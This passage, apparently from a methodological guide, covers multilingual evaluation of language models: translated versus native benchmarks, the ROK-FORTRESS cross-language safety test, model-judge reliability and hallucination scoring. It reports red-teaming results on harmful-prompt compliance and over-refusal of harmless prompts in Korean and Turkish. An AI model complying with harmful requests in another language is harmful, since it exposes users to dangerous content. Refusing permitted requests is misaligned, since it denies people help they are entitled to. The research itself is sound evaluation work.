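Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues had judged translated tests more favourably in 2024. They compared 17 models' average scores on their five tests with Chatbot Arena ratings for conversations in each language. The rank correlations were 0.43 for Czech, 0.75 for French and 0.86 for Polish, compared with 0.62 for the original English tests, so translation did not generally weaken the link with human preference.

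The two studies report very different correlations even for the same exam. For MMLU in French, Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024) report 0.804, while Wu and colleagues report 0.398. The two groups used different translation software. Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues also tested mostly openly available models with under 100 billion parameters, whereas Wu and colleagues tested popular models more generally. The choice of models could explain much of the gap, because almost any test will put models in roughly the right order if some are very weak and others are strong.

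### Allowing for general model strength

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong models do well on nearly everything, so two tests can rank the same models highest without measuring the same thing. It raises this objection to both *MultiLoKo* and the study of 2,000 benchmarks. The objection also applies to the 2024 correlations, which Thellmann and Stadler helped to produce.

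They paired MMLU, translated by DeepL, with native tests in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. This gave seven pairings, and they ran 29 models on each. They then tried to predict each model's native score in two ways. The simpler prediction used only the size of the model and its score on Belebele, a reading test available in all five languages. The fuller prediction added the translated MMLU score:

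$$\text{native score} = a + b_1 \log(\text{size}) + b_2\,(\text{reading score}) + b_3\,(\text{translated MMLU score}).$$

If adding translated-test scores clearly improves the prediction of native-test scores, the translated test provides information about native performance beyond what the model's size and its ability to read the language provide. The improvement is the extra share of the variation in native scores that the prediction accounts for.

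| Native test | Material | Rank agreement | Extra variation explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8 points | robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | local exams | 0.87 | 7.6 points | robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | a broadcaster's quizzes | 0.85 | 4.1 points | robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 points | robust |
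| INCLUDE (Estonian) | local exams | 0.72 | 5.9 points | marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 0.9 points | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 3.5 points | none |

The rank agreement here is Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models come out in the same order. A value of 0.89 means about 95 per cent of pairs do, and 0.51 means about 75 per cent. A "robust" result had to be statistically significant and to hold both when the researchers repeatedly resampled the models and when they removed any one of the 17 model families. For SwedishFacts, the extra 3.5 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

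The Danish citizenship exam shows why it matters to control for model size and reading ability. Its agreement with translated MMLU is 0.82, but most of that seems to come from the models' general ability. With both controls in the prediction, the translated score adds less than one point, and the result is no longer significant when certain model families are left out.

Exam-ET's gain is small partly because size and reading ability already account for 95 per cent of the variation, so there is little left to explain.

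Overall, the translated exam was most useful when the native test covered similar school or university subjects. Familiarity with MMLU's content probably doesn't explain this, because the pattern was similar when the researchers also controlled for each model's English MMLU score. The SwedishFacts result is harder to interpret. That test has the most local content, but it is also the only one with open-ended answers, so the format may explain the result.

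The study compares tests with other tests, not with users' votes, so it does not settle the disagreement over human preference. It covers only DeepL translations and five northern European languages. Its estimates are also fairly rough because it includes only 29 models.

### Separating local questions from general ones

Instead of choosing between translated and native tests, a tester can label the questions in a translated test. Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, marks questions as culturally sensitive or culturally neutral. In its smaller edition, several people judged each question, and Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues report that a question is neutral if more than half of them thought it needed no cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. For instance, a question about the boiling point of water would be neutral, and one about the US Senate would be sensitive.

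About 28 per cent of Global MMLU is culturally sensitive. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to apply similar labels to the native tests, and found that 14 per cent of Skolprov and 98 per cent of SwedishFacts were culturally sensitive. The labels are not always clear-cut. In a check by three native speakers per question, all three agreed on 91 per cent of the Estonian items but only 65 per cent of the Norwegian ones.

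*Global MMLU* reported that model rankings shift on culturally sensitive questions. *Gold vs. Translation* found very little shift. In the languages it studied, the rankings on sensitive and neutral questions had a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.94. The cultural sensitivity label was also a poor predictor of when translated MMLU would be a useful stand-in. The Norwegian quizzes and the Lithuanian exams both contain plenty of culturally sensitive material, but the translated test still added information about them. A translated test's usefulness seems to depend on whether it covers the same material as the test it stands in for, which the sensitivity label captures only partly.

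The split is still useful for comparing languages. In the leaflet test, the tester could label questions about doses as neutral and questions about phone numbers, insurance or prescriptions as local. If Swahili scores are low only on the local questions, she should check whether the American settings are the cause before concluding that the model is weak in Swahili.

### Moving the setting as well as the language

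Cultural adaptation deliberately changes the setting, but if the language changes at the same time, nobody can tell which change affected the result. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a safety test from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, avoids this problem by using four versions of the same scenario.

| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | original | adapted only |
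| Korean | translated only | translated and adapted |

The test has 1,235 harmful prompts about national security and public safety, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. The setting matters for 670 of the prompts, which have all four versions. The other 565 contain nothing tied to a country, so they exist only in English and Korean.

Native Korean speakers adapted the prompts by hand. They picked out the American institutions, people and places in a prompt, translated the text, replaced those references with Korean equivalents, and translated the result back into English to check it. They made the same replacements in the scoring criteria. Other reviewers then checked that the Korean sounded natural and that the intent had not changed.

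Lee and colleagues found that models were safer in a Korean setting than in an American one. They had expected the opposite, on the theory that safety training focuses on Western examples. They scored the answers of 14 models from 0 (safest) to 100, with more weight on the most dangerous content. Switching from English to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4.

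For most models, the two effects added up. But for two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the language effect was 7 to 8 points smaller in the Korean setting than in the American one. Testing only with translated American scenarios would have overstated how much more cautious these two models are in Korean.

Other studies have found that Korean adaptation makes models less safe. Lee and colleagues point to CAGE, which used prompts written by a language model and covered a wider range of harms, and to KSAFE-MM, which added images and new harmful requests about Korean subjects. Unlike KSAFE-MM, *ROK-FORTRESS* kept the intent of each original request. Because the designs differ so much, the results do not directly contradict each other, but they do rule out a general claim that a local setting makes models safer.

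Red-teamers, people who try to get unsafe answers out of a model, had refined the original prompts by trying them repeatedly on American models. Lee and colleagues also suspected that wording tuned this way might be less effective in Korean, even if the meaning survived. To check, they reduced all 1,235 prompts to short, direct requests and measured how often each model complied.

The gap between English and Korean nearly disappeared, falling to 0.9 percentage points on average, although this is a difference in compliance rates, not in the 100-point harm score. The average is small because opposite differences partly cancelled out. Five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, while five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points.

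For the open models, the apparent safety in Korean was largely an artefact of translation. Testers who translate elaborate English attack prompts should also include plain requests, or they may mistake an attack that no longer works for a careful model. They also need the harmless prompts, because some models refused up to about twice as many of those in Korean as in English.

### Checking the prompts

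It is best to start with a small pilot. Al Sahili and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Thinking write three sets of translation instructions, then tried each set with five translation models on 70 Thai items. A translation passed if it had the right structure, kept the numbers and didn't look like a refusal. All 70 passed when GPT-5.1 used instructions that stressed the purpose of each test, while 68 passed with GPT-5-mini. They chose GPT-5-mini because translating the whole collection with it would cost about $97 instead of $145.

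They then ran the translation and checked the results. In the two sets for which they kept repair records, 978 of 6,820 translations (about 14 per cent) failed the checks. They translated each failed item again from the English original, because patching a faulty translation could leave its omissions in place. They counted the four items that never passed as missing.

These checks concern form, so an untranslated prompt can pass them. A separate language check found that 274 items, or 1.2 per cent of those examined, were still in English. Most were in XSTest, a set of short questions for measuring over-refusal. Leaving such items in would pull the results for every language towards the English result.

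The next step is **back-translation**, in which a second system translates the Swahili prompt back into English and the tester compares the result with the original. This makes it easy to spot dropped sentences and wrong numbers in a language she can't read. Al Sahili and colleagues used NLLB, an open translation model, and got average similarity scores of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1.

But back-translation can raise false alarms, because the second system also makes errors. It can also hide real errors in the prompt. If the Swahili prompt uses a word for any beverage, it may come back as "Can I take these with a drink?", which matches the original exactly. Stiff phrasing also often comes back as normal English.

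**Automatic quality scores** come from models that compare a translation with the original and estimate how good it is. They are good at finding gross failures. Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues found the untranslated fragments in their tests by checking translations with very low scores. But the scores miss finer differences. The DeepL translations and the earlier set both averaged 0.82, even though the models being tested answered one version correctly and the other incorrectly in more than a fifth of cases.

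The scores also aren't calibrated across languages, so a score of 0.86 in Bengali and 0.81 in Arabic doesn't mean the Bengali prompt is better. The tester can use the scores to sort the prompts within each language and have people read the lowest-scoring ones first.

A model judge can check more directly whether the intent survived translation, but the result depends on how the tester sets up the task. When Al Sahili and colleagues showed the judge Gemma 3 12B each translation beside its English source, it rated 99.6 per cent as keeping their intent or mathematical content. When it labelled each safety prompt as harmful or harmless without seeing the other versions, 6.7 per cent of the prompts it had labelled harmful in English were labelled harmless in translation.

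Neither figure is a reliable error rate. Judges tend to be lenient when they see both texts, and this judge matched the original labels on only 88.7 per cent of the English prompts, so many of the label changes are probably its own mistakes. But even a rough figure is useful when the gap between languages is large. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5 per cent of the unsafe XSTest prompts in English and 69.5 per cent in Turkish. The judge's labels suggest that about 7 per cent of harmful prompts were no longer harmful in Turkish, perhaps more in XSTest, where many prompts are borderline. Bad translation could explain part of the 28-point drop, but probably not most of it.

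**Native review** is the only one of these checks that reliably shows whether a prompt sounds like something a person would write, but reviewers can read only a limited number of prompts. Al Sahili and colleagues planned for bilingual reviewers to read 15 items in each language, and had no finished results when they published. If reviewers find no errors in 15 randomly chosen items, the true error rate could still be as high as 18 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). With 100 error-free items, that limit falls to about 3 per cent.

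A reviewer who sees the English first may also read its meaning into a clumsy translation. For the leaflet test, it would be better to give a Swahili speaker only the Swahili leaflet and question and ask her to answer, much as the annotators did for *MultiLoKo*. If she can't answer it, a wrong answer from the model shows little. Afterwards, she can read the English and mark anything that changed. This check won't show whether the question is equally hard in both languages, and a single reviewer may not notice phrasing that sounds odd to speakers from another region.

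If the tester rejects a question that nobody can repair, she should remove it from the comparison in every language, including English. Otherwise the Swahili and English averages will cover different questions, and she will lose the main benefit of parallel prompts.

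## Scoring answers with human raters and model judges

In the leaflet test, a model answers 200 questions three times each in English and six other languages, producing 4,200 answers. Few teams can pay people to read all of them, so most testers leave at least part of the scoring to software, which may score Swahili less accurately than English.

### Four ways to score an answer

The cheapest scorer is a program that applies a fixed rule, such as searching the answer for "3" or "three". It gives the same result every time, but a rule that works in English can fail in other languages. "Three tablets" in Swahili is *vidonge vitatu*, so a program that searches for the dictionary form *tatu* as a separate word would mark a correct answer wrong. A fixed rule also can't be used to check whether a paragraph of advice goes beyond the leaflet.

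A trained classifier is a model trained to attach one kind of label, such as "harmful" or "unsupported". It is fast but may do badly in languages its training data barely covered. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which safety judges, including the classifier Llama Guard, had more trouble with a Hindi test set than with English.

Human raters read the answer and apply written instructions. They can notice stiff phrasing or a local reference that software misses, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other.

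A model judge gets a prompt that describes its role, the criteria and the format of the verdict. It can judge a single answer, with a yes or no or a score from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two answers, which is called a pairwise choice. Pairwise choices are useful for ranking models by helpfulness but a poor fit for safety, since both answers may be harmful. Either kind of judgment can use a rubric, which spells out what each score means (e.g. "2: right dose, but adds advice that is not in the leaflet").

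Model judges have known biases even in English. Zheng and colleagues, who coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023, found that a judge can favour an answer because it appears in a certain position in the prompt, is longer, or was generated by the judge itself.

### Agreement and kappa

To check a model judge, the tester has people label some of the same answers and counts how often the labels match. This raw agreement can be misleading. If nearly all the answers are harmless, a judge that labels everything harmless will match the people's labels almost every time.

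Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement between two raters and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here are two invented sets of 100 answers.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 15 | 0 |
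| Only the human says harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Only the judge says harmful | 10 | 4 |
| Both say harmless | 70 | 92 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 65% | 92.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | −0.04 |

In set B the judge agrees with the human more often, yet kappa is slightly below zero because the judge missed all four harmful answers. The low score is appropriate here, but when one label is rare, a handful of answers can change kappa a lot. Testers should therefore also report the four counts used to calculate it.

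Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, then corrects for chance using the overall share of each label. The "raters" can also be one model judge's verdicts on the same answer in different languages.

### Does a judge give the same verdict in every language?

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) used Fleiss' kappa this way. The study gave five judges parallel questions and answers from five tasks, covering 25 languages in all. Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, so a perfect judge would accept all of them. The instructions were in English and named the language of the answer.

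Results for two of the judges on the yes/no version were:

| Task | GPT-4o: accepted | GPT-4o: kappa | Aya Expanse: accepted | Aya Expanse: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 92% | 0.37 | 97% | 0.30 |
| School mathematics | 85% | 0.24 | 56% | 0.19 |
| Translation | 86% | 0.17 | 93% | 0.13 |
| Dialogue | 80% | 0.37 | 87% | 0.38 |
| Summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 90% | 0.34 |

The paper gives an average kappa of about 0.3, which other papers often repeat. The values in its main results are lower, averaging 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

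Some of these very low numbers come from the skew in set B above. GPT-3.5 accepted 98 per cent of the answers about a passage and had a kappa of only 0.14. By the definition of Fleiss' kappa, those figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.54 on summaries, the highest in the study, implies raw agreement of only about 79 per cent. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, also warn that kappa drops sharply when a judge scores only good answers.

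But skew doesn't explain every low kappa. Llama 3.3 accepted 54 per cent of the translations, close to an even split, yet its kappa was 0.15. That implies raw agreement of about 58 per cent, when chance alone would give 50. Aya Expanse did almost as badly on mathematics.

Judges' scores in English generally agreed more with their scores in European languages than with those in other languages. On questions about a passage, Cohen's kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics, one judge's kappa between English and Telugu was 0.002.

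Fu and Liu conclude that neither size nor multilingual training directly makes a judge more consistent. Versions of Qwen 2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters showed no steady trend, and the 14-billion version beat the largest one on translation. Aya Expanse, which its developers trained specifically for many languages, did not stand out. The evidence on training is weaker than that on size, because Aya was the only such model in the study and differs from the other four in many ways. The choice of model does matter, since GPT-4o's kappa was higher than GPT-3.5's on every task.

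A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by accepting every answer. This study could not have detected such a judge because it included no wrong answers.

### How often researchers check their judges

The 2026 review of model judges looked at how researchers use them. The reviewers searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, for papers on model judges and got 650 results. Adding terms such as "multilingual" and "low-resource" reduced these to 49. The reviewers read those papers and removed the ones that did not use a model to evaluate text, which left 33.

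Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but the comparison often covered only some of the languages. In one case, researchers built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of those used judges in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. The Nepali paper justified its use of GPT-4o by citing work on the model's general multilingual ability.

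The judges also varied little. GPT models were judges in 26 of the 33 papers and the only judges in ten. Fifteen papers relied on a single model family. Relying on one family is riskier in languages that few models handle well, because the judge is then more likely to be scoring its own answers or those of a closely related model.

The search covered only titles and abstracts in one archive up to November 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Still, a tester who picks a judge because a published Swahili study used it should first check whether the judge has been validated in Swahili.

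### Judges against human choices

Direct comparisons with people give more favourable results, at least for some languages. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeaExam and SeaBench*, had native linguists write 100 open-ended questions each in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, with follow-up questions and reference answers. One linguist per language then compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and cast 600 votes.

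The judges scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a difference of one point or less as a tie. GPT-4o matched the linguists in 64.9 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for random choices. Its agreement was 68.7 per cent in Thai and 58.7 per cent in Vietnamese. Without the ties, average agreement rose to 91.3 per cent, against 50 per cent for random choices.

The higher figure leaves out the close calls, which are the hardest to judge. It suggests that GPT-4o rarely prefers the clearly worse answer, but not that it can detect small differences. Liu and colleagues also had only one rater per language, so nobody knows how often a second Vietnamese linguist would have agreed with the first. For comparison, they cite a similar English test in which people agreed with each other 65 per cent of the time when ties were counted and 81.5 per cent when they were left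 out.

*MM-Eval* (2024) is a larger test of model judges that covers 18 core languages and does more than translate an English test. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy, 2025) lists results for MM-Eval's reasoning questions. GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 79 per cent of the time in English, 80 per cent in Swahili and 87 per cent in Telugu. Hercule 7B, a model trained as a judge, averaged 54 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

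So a strong judge isn't always worse in a low-resource language. This is consistent with the erratic Telugu verdicts that Fu and Liu found, because a judge can be equally accurate in two languages but make mistakes on different items. The *MM-Eval* questions may also be easier in some languages than in others.

How well a model judge agrees with people also depends on its task. In a study of ten Indian languages by Watts and colleagues, which the 2026 review summarises, agreement between GPT-4 and people had an average kappa of 0.49 for pairwise choices and 0.31 for scores on single answers. Agreement on single answers was especially low in Bengali and Odia. But people and GPT-4 ranked the models fairly similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.76. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank models but too unreliable to label individual answers, and a table of unsafe response rates depends on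 those labels.

### Choosing the judge's instructions

Mehrabi and colleagues tested how much the instructions given to model judges matter. They prompted four openly available judges in nine ways, across 27 languages and four tasks, and collected about 1.07 million scores from 1 to 5. Most of the answers being scored were human-written references, as in the study by Fu and Liu.

The choice of judge accounted for 8.7 per cent of the variation in scores and the choice of prompt for 1.2 per cent. The combination of the two accounted for another 5.6 per cent, so a prompt that raised one judge's scores often lowered another's. A tester therefore can't copy a prompt from a study of a different judge and expect it to work equally well.

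The language of the rubric can change the scores. Compared with a plain English prompt, instructions in the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya Expanse's average fell by 2.16 points on a scale that spans four points.

Much of Gemma's gain may have little to do with language, because its scores were unusually low with the plain English prompt and recovered under the other prompts too. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some languages, so part of Aya's drop in Yoruba may come from a bad translation of the rubric.

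Higher scores aren't necessarily better scores, so comparison with people is more informative. For 11 African languages, Mehrabi and colleagues had human ratings of machine translations. The rank correlations between the judges' scores and the human ratings were:

| Judge's instructions | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, with the role of a professional translator | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
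| English, with a warning not to penalise other languages | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| In the language of the answer | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| English, translating the answer before scoring it | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

English instructions look like the safer default. Instructions in the answer's language helped Gemma, badly hurt Aya, and made little difference to the two Qwen models. The best combination reached only 0.46, so none of these judges is a close substitute for a human rater on single translations.

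All four judges did worse when they translated first than with either English prompt. But the task was to rate translations, and a judge that turns a clumsy Yoruba sentence into good English removes the errors it should be marking. The loss may be smaller when the judge is checking whether an answer contains harmful instructions. Each judge also translated the text itself, within the same response, so the result is weak evidence about dedicated translation software.

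Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy translated the request and the answer into English only to draw up a checklist, then gave the judge the checklist with the untranslated text. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge, average accuracy on the *MM-Eval* reasoning questions was 77 per cent, compared with 64 per cent without the method. On chat questions, the average rose only from 72 to 75 per cent, and accuracy in German fell from 75 to 60 per cent. They took the figures for the model without the method from another paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the change.

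In the leaflet test, scoring translated answers is risky for faithfulness, because a translator may drop the "with food" that makes an answer unsupported.

Asking a model judge for a short explanation is an easy improvement. With a general rubric, it raised GPT-4o's kappa across languages from 0.25 to 0.32 on questions about a passage. A more detailed rubric did not help in the same test, perhaps because the task was already familiar to the model.

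### Using several judges

A majority vote among several judges protects a tester against relying on a single bad judge. Fu and Liu combined three open models and found that the vote was usually much more consistent across languages than the worst of the three. But on yes/no verdicts, the vote had a higher kappa than the best single judge on only two of the five tasks.

In *SeaBench*, a combination of judges agreed with people 65.7 per cent of the time when ties were included, less than one percentage point higher than GPT-4o alone. Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, which is likely if they were trained on similar data. For example, voting among three judges won't correct an error if all three misread the same Tigrinya idiom.

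Several model judges may be more useful for finding difficult answers. The tester can send a human rater every answer the judges disagree on, along with a random sample of those they agree on. Without that sample, the tester would miss the errors that the judges share.

### How judge errors create or hide a gap

Two numbers describe a judge that labels answers as harmful or harmless. Its **sensitivity** is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its **specificity** is the share of harmless answers that it leaves alone. If the true unsafe rate is $\theta$, the judge flags some harmful answers correctly and some harmless ones by mistake, so

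$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to model judges:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Say the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in English, but only 0.70 and 0.85 in Swahili.

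| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| The judge hides a gap: flagged rate | 20% | 20% |
| True rate | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| The judge creates a gap: flagged rate | 13.5% | 20.5% |
| True rate | 10% | 10% |

If the judge flags 20 per cent of answers in both languages, the model looks equally safe in both, although its true unsafe rate is nearly twice as high in English. If the true rate is 10 per cent in both, the model looks much less safe in Swahili. False alarms cause most of this distortion because most of the answers are harmless, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

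The correction is simple, but it relies on several assumptions:

- The human labels are right.
- The judge does better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this as a true positive rate above the false positive rate, which keeps the bottom of the fraction above zero.
- The answers used to measure the judge are independent of those in the test, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes when it works out the uncertainty.
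- The judge's error rates are the same in both sets of answers. A tester can't use English error rates for Swahili, and should be careful about using rates from one model's answers for another's. A judge that catches blunt harmful answers may miss hedged ones.

The estimate can also be negative. If the judge flagged 12 per cent of the Swahili answers, the formula would give −5.5 per cent. This means that the error rates used in the formula are wrong for these answers, or that the flagged rate fell below the expected false-alarm rate by chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1.

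### How many human labels are enough

The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and small samples make the corrected rate very uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make the same point. The researchers checked their judge, GPT-5.4, against human labels on 164 pairs. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 0.871, and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968. The researchers then repeatedly resampled both the papers and the judge's error rates so that the final intervals included the uncertainty about the judge.

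The table uses the same reasoning to give a rough guide for the example above, in which the judge flags 20 per cent of the answers. It assumes 500 test answers per language and human labels split evenly between harmful and harmless answers. The margins are approximate, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Human labels per language | English: 17.6% | Swahili: 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 7 points | ± 18 points |
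| 200 | ± 6 points | ± 13 points |
| 400 | ± 5 points | ± 10 points |
| 1,000 | ± 5 points | ± 8 points |

With 100 labels, the Swahili estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. Even 1,000 labels in each language would not reliably establish the 8.5-point gap between them, because the gap's uncertainty includes the uncertainty in both estimates.

It would be better to drop a judge this weak. If people labelled 400 randomly chosen Swahili answers and the tester counted the harmful ones, the margin of error would be about 3 points instead of 10. A judge saves work when it is accurate, or when the tester can reuse the same labels for many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this reuse depends on the judge's error rates staying the same from model to model. It also considers PPI++, which starts from human labels on the tested model's own answers and uses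 the judge's verdicts to reduce the uncertainty, so it needs new labels for every model.

No single number of labels is always enough. A reasonable approach is to start with about 200 per language, calculate the margin, then decide whether to label more or rely on people entirely. The sample must include answers that the judge did not flag, because raters who check only flagged answers will find the false alarms but none of the harmful answers that the judge missed.

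### The limits of human raters

Human labels aren't always right either. People disagree about whether vague advice is harmful or whether a summary leaves out something important, and a majority vote among three raters can hide that the answer is debatable. The 2026 review describes a study in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than human raters when the raters disagreed, mostly in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. In such cases, the correct score isn't obvious.

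Raters also differ in how well they know the subject and the regional variety of the language. The review therefore recommends that researchers report how they chose their raters and what language skills and subject knowledge those raters have.

Scores are also hard to compare between languages because different people usually rate each one. If the Thai rater is stricter than the Vietnamese one, the model will look worse in Thai. Shared instructions and practice examples help, but they don't show whether the raters apply the same standard. To check, the tester can ask bilingual raters to rate some English answers and their Swahili translations, in random order and some days apart. If they are consistently harsher on one version, part of the gap in scores between the two languages comes from the rating or the translation.

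At least two people should label part of the sample in each language. The kappa between them is a benchmark for the judge. If two Swahili raters reach a kappa of only 0.5, a judge that reaches 0.5 with each of them is doing about as well as another person would. In that case, the instructions probably need more work than the judge.

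## Testing faithfulness across languages

A clinic in Tanzania may stock a medicine whose leaflet comes only in English. If a patient gives a language model the leaflet's text and asks about it in Swahili, the source and the answer will be in different languages, and whoever scores the answer has to understand both.

### Scoring one answer

The tester starts with a source that contains the answer. For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš had GPT-4 write questions about Wikipedia articles in 30 languages. They checked a sample by hand in five of the languages and found that the article contained the answer 98 per cent of the time. It also helps if the source contains unusual details, because otherwise a model could ignore the source and still answer correctly from memory.

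Take a leaflet for an invented medicine: "Adults: take one tablet at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m. Do not take more than three tablets in 24 hours. Do not use for more than five days." The patient asks in Swahili how to take it, and the model answers: *Meza vidonge visivyozidi vitatu kwa siku, baada ya kula. Meza cha kwanza saa mbili asubuhi. Usitumie dawa hii kwa zaidi ya siku saba.*

The tester splits this answer into claims, the smallest statements that can be right or wrong separately, and checks each one against the leaflet.

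| Claim in the answer | In the leaflet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No more than three tablets a day | the same limit | supported |
| Take them after eating | nothing about food | unsupported addition |
| Take the first at *saa mbili asubuhi* | 8 a.m. | supported |
| Do not use for more than seven days | five days | contradiction |

The third claim is easy to misjudge because Swahili speakers count the hours of the day from about dawn. *Saa mbili asubuhi*, literally "hour two in the morning", means 8 a.m., so a judge that translates it word for word will wrongly report a contradiction.

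The last step is to calculate the error rate, which depends on the unit counted. Two of the four claims lack support, a rate of 50 per cent. Two of the three sentences contain an unsupported claim, or 67 per cent. If the tester marks only the words *baada ya kula* ("after eating") and *saba* ("seven"), 4 of the 23 words are unsupported, or 17 per cent. If she counts answers with at least one error, the rate is 100 per cent.

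### Three test designs

| Design | What the tester does | What it measures | Main problem across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | splits each answer and checks every part | share of claims without support | splitting and checking must both work in the language |
| Span marking | marks the unsupported words | share of words, or of answers, with an error | people disagree about which words to mark |
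| Planted errors | puts a known error into a correct answer and looks for it | how well a detector works | the planted errors may be unlike real ones |

*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) extended FActScore, a claim-checking method, to biographies in 19 languages. It compared the biographies with Wikipedia pages and found that hallucination rates differed, especially between high- and low-resource languages. Designs like this risk counting a true claim as a hallucination when the reference page is too short to include it, so an identical biography could show a higher hallucination rate in a language with shorter Wikipedia pages.

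Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, checked whole sentences instead of claims. Their evaluator is a language model that receives the source and one sentence, gives a short reason and picks one of nine categories. These include "no error", content that is not in the source, a wrong entity, and a wrong circumstance such as a time or place. They found that judging sentences separately helped. But some sentences are unclear out of context. For example, *Meza cha kwanza* ("take the first one") doesn't mention tablets, so an evaluator that receives it without the surrounding sentences may misinterpret it.

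Span marking shows where the error is, but raters can disagree about where a span starts and ends. If a second rater marks *siku saba* ("seven days") instead of *saba*, the word rate in the example rises from 17 to 22 per cent, even though both raters found the same errors.

### How well people and judges agree

In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition, 43 teams submitted 2,618 attempts at marking hallucinated spans in chat models' answers in 14 languages. The organisers reported that the amount of hallucination varied between languages and that annotators often disagreed about which text to mark.

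ul Islam and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers and then insert errors into them. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, they also recruited five annotators per language to mark the errors without seeing GPT-4's own list. With 300 answers in each language, the German annotators marked 1,777 spans and the Arabic annotators 667. GPT-4 may have inserted more errors in German, or the German annotators may have been stricter. On average, the annotators agreed more with GPT-4's list than with each other.

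Annotators agree more about errors when they can compare the altered text with the correct one. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed annotators both versions and asked what kind of error the altered one contained, if any. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 in English, 0.79 in Arabic, 0.76 in Turkish and 0.74 in Hindi. This agreement shows that the annotators understood the categories, but not that they would have found the errors without the correct text.

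Model judges can disagree even more. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes a test in which two judges scored the same 1,000 summaries from the BanSum dataset. GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5 per cent. Five annotators then checked 200 of the summaries blind. The paper concludes that GPT-5.2 was too generous, since it gave high marks even to summaries with small factual errors. Using a different judge for each language could therefore produce a 25-point gap in hallucination rates between languages, even if the summaries were equally faithful.

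### Which errors are easiest to recognise

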